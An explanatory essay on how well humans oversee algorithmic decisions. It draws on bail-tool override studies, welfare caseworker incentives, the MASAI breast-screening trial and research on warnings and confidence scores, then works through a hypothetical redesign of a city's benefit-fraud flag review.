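In many US courts, judges see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. The judge can ignore it. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that early studies found these tools had either no effect on detention or a much smaller one than the sharp reduction supporters had expected.

In a well-known study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined Kentucky, which had required judges to consider a risk assessment. Stevenson found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges went back to their old habits. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the literature, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

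Judges do override the tool, but another study of Kentucky, by Alex Albright, gives a reason to doubt that they correct its mistakes. As De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise it, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in detention.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) directly measured the quality of overrides in 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the tool's recommendation in 18% of cases, rejecting about 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

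The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, because a judge who releases fewer people will see less misconduct whether or not they choose well. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes of detained defendants from people whom other judges had released.

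On average, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the tool's would have, an increase of 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% of them did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the tool.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the tool did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to things that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

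A court that tracked only override rates couldn't have told these judges apart. Ordering them all to override less would have improved most judges' decisions but made the best judges' decisions worse.

#### A judge who did better than the tool

The randomised bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests the opposite. Ben-Michael and colleagues also used its interim data, on 1,891 cases, to estimate what would have happened if the tool had decided alone.

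| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 37,855 | 1,891 |
| Judges' decisions that went against the tool | 18% | 30% without seeing its recommendation, 24% after seeing it |
| Judges compared with the tool alone | 90% of judges did worse | The judge tended to do better |

The Dane County tool was harsher than the judge. Of the 232 recommendations the judge saw and rejected, 162 were for cash bail. If the court had always followed the tool, it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail, particularly on non-white arrestees. But the judge's overrides were not reliably right either, because seeing the recommendations did not help the judge choose which to reject.

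The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested how well the tool ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as issued, including the tool's cut-off for cash bail. A tool that ranks people well but sets the cut-off too low would do well on the first test but badly on the second. In that case, a court could prevent many bad recommendations by moving the cut-off, without relying on judges to spot them one by one.

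### Why staff approve flags they doubt

The Polish counsellors had the formal authority to disagree with the system, but disagreeing was harder for them than agreeing. A simple calculation shows how much this difference can matter.

Let *p* be the probability, in the caseworker's own opinion, that a flag is wrong. If the city considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, the caseworker should reject the flag whenever *p* is above 50%. But suppose that approving a wrong flag costs the caseworker 1 unit of trouble, because few claimants complain and the model made the same mistake. Rejecting a correct flag costs 4 units, because a manager will ask why the caseworker let a fraudulent claim through. Writing the justification costs another 0.5. A caseworker who wants to avoid trouble will reject a flag only if

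*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 4 + 0.5, which rearranges to *p* > 0.9

This caseworker will approve a flag they think is 80% likely to be wrong. Better training in spotting errors would do little to help the claimant, since the caseworker already suspects this one. The numbers are invented, but any extra work or risk that comes only with disagreeing will raise the level of doubt a caseworker needs before objecting.

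The paperwork also takes time from other reviews. If the city's caseworkers caught all 300 wrong flags in a month and spent five minutes justifying each rejection, they would need another 25 hours, which is almost all the time three caseworkers have to spare.

Targets can have a similar effect. Cigna's scorecards counted cleared cases, so a doctor who took time to open a file would fall behind. Polish job centres with better results received extra money that they could pay out as bonuses, and staff tended to offer programmes to the people most likely to find work. A counsellor who moved someone out of the third profile would have added a harder case to the candidates for those programmes.

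Yet people sometimes override a system despite obstacles. Workers at the Allegheny hotline needed a supervisor's approval to turn down a "mandatory" investigation, and still turned down about a third of them. They had useful information and experience, and their agency had reason to accept refusals because it investigated as many cases as its resources allowed, so each one turned down left room for another. For Cigna, a doctor's disagreement would have meant a longer review and a claim to pay. These incentives may explain part of the difference in how often staff overrode the two systems, although nobody has tested this.

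*How Context Matters*, a field study of the Polish system published in July 2025, argues that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. It groups what influences caseworkers' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Niklas's account for AlgorithmWatch fits this argument. Every office had the same software and the same right to change a profile, but in many areas staff effectively left the decision to the computer, while in others they treated its result as one part of a broader assessment.

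### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, as quoted by the EDPS, uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, although that part protects the human driver.

The person who takes the blame typically had little control over what went wrong. The Uber crash in Tempe only partly fits this pattern, because the company's decisions contributed to the crash but the operator did commit misconduct. A Cigna denial letter fits better in some ways, because it carried the signature of a doctor who, according to former employees, had not seen the patient's records. But the reporting led people to blame the company at least as much as the doctors.

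Elish's idea describes a risk, but these cases can't show how often it happens. The Polish counsellors feared getting into trouble for disagreeing with the software, whereas a person in a moral crumple zone gets into trouble for failing to disagree. An overseer can face both risks and will probably try to avoid whichever seems more likely. For a benefits caseworker, the likelier one is often blame for disagreeing, because a manager can see every override in the log but may never hear from a claimant who was wrongly investigated.

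Removing all blame wouldn't solve this. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. Accountability can make overseers more careful if they answer for approvals as well as overrides, and if they have a fair chance of getting the decision right.

Suppose a city manager allows seven minutes for each review, and a caseworker approves a wrong flag that leads to an eviction. The log will contain the caseworker's name and the time of the approval. An inquiry may never reach the manager unless the impact assessment recorded who set the seven-minute limit.

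## Designs that help overseers catch errors

Giving caseworkers more than seven minutes per flag would remove one obstacle, but the city can also change what they see, when they see it and which files they read. Researchers have tested many such changes, but mostly one at a time and rarely in a real office.

### Judging the case before seeing the output

If a caseworker reads the payslips before learning why the model flagged the claim, they have their own opinion to compare with the model's output. Software can enforce this order by hiding the output until the caseworker has recorded a provisional decision. Other designs delay the output or show it only on request, to make people stop and think.

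In a 2021 online experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared these three designs with ordinary explanations of AI advice. People followed wrong advice less often with the three designs, but they gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best. Caseworkers who dislike a step may avoid it, for instance by entering the same provisional decision on every file.

Deciding first doesn't fully protect people from bad advice either. Doctors using CORA, the assistant that cites its sources, answered each question before seeing CORA's answer, but still gave up some right answers when CORA was wrong.

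### Warnings about AI error

A warning is the easiest remedy to add, since it takes one sentence on a screen. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested one in three experiments, the first with 175 students and the next two with 198 and 243 online participants. Participants played clinicians who had to decide whether tissue samples showed a disease, which depended on whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly and always got the same kind of sample wrong. The researchers then switched the AI off for 25 more samples.

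The table gives participants' error rates on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read beforehand | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning that AI can err | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
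| 3 | General warning that AI can err | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The general warning worked well in the second experiment but hardly at all in the third while the AI was on. Averaged over both experiments, warned participants made errors on about 24% of these samples, compared with 32% for unwarned participants. In the first experiment, "20% wrong" appeared to work better than the equivalent "80% correct", but the difference could be due to chance.

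People without the AI almost never made these mistakes (last row), so the warning prevented only a small share of the errors the AI caused. In the first experiment, the warning didn't make participants reject more correct advice, but the task was so easy that they could settle any doubt by looking again, which a caseworker often can't do. The city should still print "three in ten flags are wrong" on the review screen, but it shouldn't record the warning in the impact assessment as a safeguard that lowers the risk.

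### Explanations and confidence scores

Vicente and Matute describe the research on whether explanations help overseers as mixed. They cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to the joint performance of people and AI.

Confidence scores have a better record. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants who saw the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true judged it correctly 73.5% of the time, compared with a predicted 67.3% without the AI. A display with only three levels would do almost as well, at 73.2%. When the researchers tested the designs on new participants, the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions.

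The scores also changed how hard people worked. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's score indicated certainty than when it indicated 50:50 odds. They were also overconfident in their own judgments, since 16% of the statements they called definitely true were false.

A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the flags marked "70% likely to be right" turn out to be right. To check this, the city needs to know the outcomes of flags at every level of confidence, including those caseworkers rejected.

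### Test files, shorter sessions and second readers

The city can use test files with known answers for training as well as measurement. Wolfe and colleagues, who had shown that people miss rare targets, reported in 2007 that people found more of them after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback on each answer. The improvement lasted through longer stretches with rare targets and no feedback. This favours giving reviewers a batch of test files with many errors, followed by the answers, over hiding one error a week. Sixty files a month would take 20 hours.

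The evidence for rotating staff is mixed. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and Mackworth's observers did better after a break. But Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no benefit from changing the order in which radiologists read scans, in a 2016 trial covering about 1.2 million women in England's breast-screening programme. The second radiologist read each batch in reverse order, so that the two readers wouldn't tire on the same scans. Radiologists found cancer in 0.88% of women when the order was reversed and in 0.87% when both readers used the same order.

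Rotation costs little, so the city may as well try it. A caseload limit requires more staff or fewer flags, but without one a caseworker can't read the whole file. Variety may also keep people willing to do the work. Faas and colleagues recommend designing oversight jobs with stimulating tasks and tolerable demands, though they haven't tested whether either helps people catch more errors.

A second reader gives another chance to catch an error, provided they don't know what the first reader decided. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* cites a meta-analysis which found that double reading detects 0.44 more breast cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for about every 2,300 extra readings. Germany's screening programme has two radiologists read every scan independently (*Nationwide real-world implementation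 of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*), but it detected only about 70–72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016 (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

The city could gain more from a second reader because its caseworkers miss more wrong flags. Suppose each caseworker catches 40% of wrong flags and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones. If two caseworkers read each case, an objection from either clears the claimant, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair would catch 64% of wrong flags and wrongly reject just under 10% of correct ones.

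### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence that people and AI can do better together in routine practice comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan without AI.

In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read each of the others. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were told to look at the scan themselves before turning the marks on.

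The results below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), except for the last two rows, which come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
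| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using the AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and recalled almost no additional healthy women. Lång and colleagues estimated from the first 80,000 women that the fewer readings would save one radiologist 4.6 months of reading time.

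Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, so they include tumours that radiologists overlooked. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. This range ruled out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit. The trial therefore showed that radiologists could safely do less reading, but not that the AI prevents interval cancers.

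Although screening found 76 extra cancers, there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists would probably have found some of the other extra cancers at the next screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade early cancers that are most likely to be harmless, which is reassuring.

The scores probably helped by making cancer more common among the scans that got the most attention. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 scans with a score of 10, and in about one in 5,000 with a score of 7 or less. Lång and colleagues deliberately used the bias that a score creates, expecting radiologists to look harder at high-scoring scans and to recall fewer women with low scores.

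The software labelled 1.2% of scans as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, hid the AI's results from radiologists during their first reading and sent high-scoring scans to a joint meeting. Hernström and colleagues report that this study and a Hungarian one found only 4–5% more cancers when AI joined one reader than when two people read without it. This is a reason not to assume that hiding the AI is always best, but it doesn't prove that radiologists should see scores early, because the studies used different software.

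MASAI tested the scores, the marks and the division of readings as a package, so its results don't show how much each contributed. The trial was also run at one centre, with mostly experienced radiologists. Lång and colleagues warn that readers may rely too much on the AI as they get used to it.

### What a welfare office lacks

A welfare office that copied MASAI's division of work would lack much of what made MASAI safe. At least one radiologist read each scan, including those with the lowest scores, whereas nobody in the city reads the 9,000 claims that the model passes. The researchers also used biopsies and a cancer registry to learn which women had cancer, even when screening had missed it, but the city has no registry of wrongly paid claims.

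Radiologists also have most of the evidence they need in front of them. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist can read 50 scans an hour. A caseworker, by contrast, needs 20 minutes for a case and perhaps a phone call to the employer. Most radiologists in the trial read thousands of scans a year and had learned to read them without AI. If they were unsure, they could refer a scan to a meeting where two colleagues decided together.

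A woman recalled after screening has further tests, which usually settle whether she has cancer, whereas a benefit claimant under investigation may lose rent money before anyone establishes whether there was fraud. People who commit fraud can also learn what the model looks for and adapt, while tumours don't change their appearance to escape screening. Politicians can change the benefit rules too, so last year's test of a fraud model may be a poor guide to its current errors.

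The city can fix some of this by reading a sample of passed claims, continuing payments and letting caseworkers refer doubtful files to a colleague.

### Deciding which cases go to people

Agarwal and colleagues offer a method for dividing cases between people and AI. Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true. The AI alone is then right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V(x)* be the share of such cases that people get right when they can see *x*. The rule is to automate a case if

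*V(x)* < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

and otherwise to give it to a person, along with the AI's estimate.

In their experiment, people did better than the AI when *x* was between 0.33 and 0.69. At 0.5, people got 62% right and the AI 50%. Giving people the cases in that range and the AI the rest had a predicted accuracy of 75.1%, against 73.3% for the AI alone and 73.5% for people who saw its estimate in every case. If people judged their cases without seeing the estimate, accuracy would still be 74.8%. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from giving each case to whichever was better at it, rather than from having people and the AI work on the same case.

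How cases should be divided between people and the AI depends on the AI's quality. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, people should receive far fewer cases and would add almost nothing to overall accuracy.

In the city, 25 of the 500 flags in which the model is most confident are wrong, so the model is right 95% of the time on these, while caseworkers would be right about 92% of the time. Of the other 500 flags, 275 are wrong, so the model is right 45% of the time, while caseworkers would be right about 65% of the time. The rule would therefore automate the confident flags.

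If a needless investigation is five times as harmful as losing a correct flag, the city should have people check the confident flags too, even though it would make more mistakes in total. Counting each needless investigation as one unit of harm, the confident flags cause 25 units without review. With review, 15 wrong flags remain and about 24 correct ones are lost, for a total of just under 20 units.

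### Oversight by the institution

Some faults are almost impossible to see in a single file. If the model wrongly flags recent migrants far more often than other claimants, a caseworker who reviews claims one at a time is unlikely to notice. Michigan's faulty way of averaging wages was just as hard to spot. To find and fix such faults, somebody has to compare cases and have the power to change the rules.

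TechDispatch therefore recommends audits, sampling and feedback from affected people in addition to review by individuals. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to require that a model be retrained. The city could use appeals in the same way. If only one wrongly flagged claimant in ten objects, correcting those files helps 30 people. If an auditor also looks for the same fault in other files, some of the remaining 270 get help without objecting.

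The institution also needs a rule for when to stop using a system. Before they had results to defend, MASAI's researchers decided that they could halt the trial if radiologists using AI found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 5 under the standard method. Poland's job centres had no comparable limit, and their profiling system ran for more than four years although most offices wanted it changed.

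Under institutional oversight, the official who bought the model may not want to withdraw it, so the auditor should report to someone outside the benefits service. Audits also take months, which is too long for a claimant whose rent is due this week, so the city still needs caseworkers who can clear a flag the same day.

### A better design for the city

The city has three caseworkers and 360 hours a month for reviews. It now spends 333 of those hours reading all 1,000 flags once. If the caseworkers catch 40% of the mistaken flags, 180 claimants still face a needless investigation.

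The city should first raise the model's cut-off and drop the 200 flags in which the model is least confident. Suppose 130 of those are wrong and 70 are right. That leaves 300 uncertain flags, of which 145 are wrong, and the 500 confident ones. The caseworkers' time could then be divided as follows:

| Work | Files | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading of uncertain flags | 300 | 20 | 100 |
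| Second reading of those the first reader approved | 234 | 20 | 78 |
| Short check of confident flags | 500 | 10 | 83 |
| Random sample of claims the model passed | 120 | 20 | 40 |
| Test files with known answers | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Objections and a monthly review of errors | – | – | 39 |
| Total | | | 360 |

All the 20-minute files go into one pile, and the screen hides the model's output and any colleague's decision until the caseworker has recorded a provisional judgement. A second reader therefore can't tell beforehand that someone has already approved the flag. The screen then shows the model's reasons and how often similar flags have been wrong. Caseworkers give a short reason whether they approve or reject a flag, so approving is no longer easier. Payments continue until an investigation is finished.

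In this hypothetical example, the short check catches only 20% of wrong flags and rejects 2% of correct ones, and the two readers make unrelated mistakes.

| Per month | Now | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Needless investigations | 180 | 72 |
| Correct flags that caseworkers reject | 35 | 25 |
| Correct flags lost by raising the cut-off | 0 | 70 |
| Claims the model already missed | 200 | 200 |
| Total errors | 415 | 367 |

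Most of the improvement comes from raising the cut-off, which prevents 78 of the needless investigations, rather than from better oversight. The second reading prevents another 35, while the shorter check adds five. If the second reader missed exactly the same errors as the first, there would be 107 needless investigations, still far fewer than now. However, 70 more suspect claims go unexamined, which a city that cares more about lost money than about innocent claimants might not accept.

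These figures are guesses until the city tests them, which it could do by using the new design for a random half of its claims for six months. If the figures are right, about 11% of investigations under the new design will find nothing wrong, and the share would almost never exceed 15% in any month by chance. The city should decide in advance that if it does, an official outside the benefits service will pause the model and find out why. If a caseworker falls ill, the city should flag fewer claims rather than reduce the time spent on each file.
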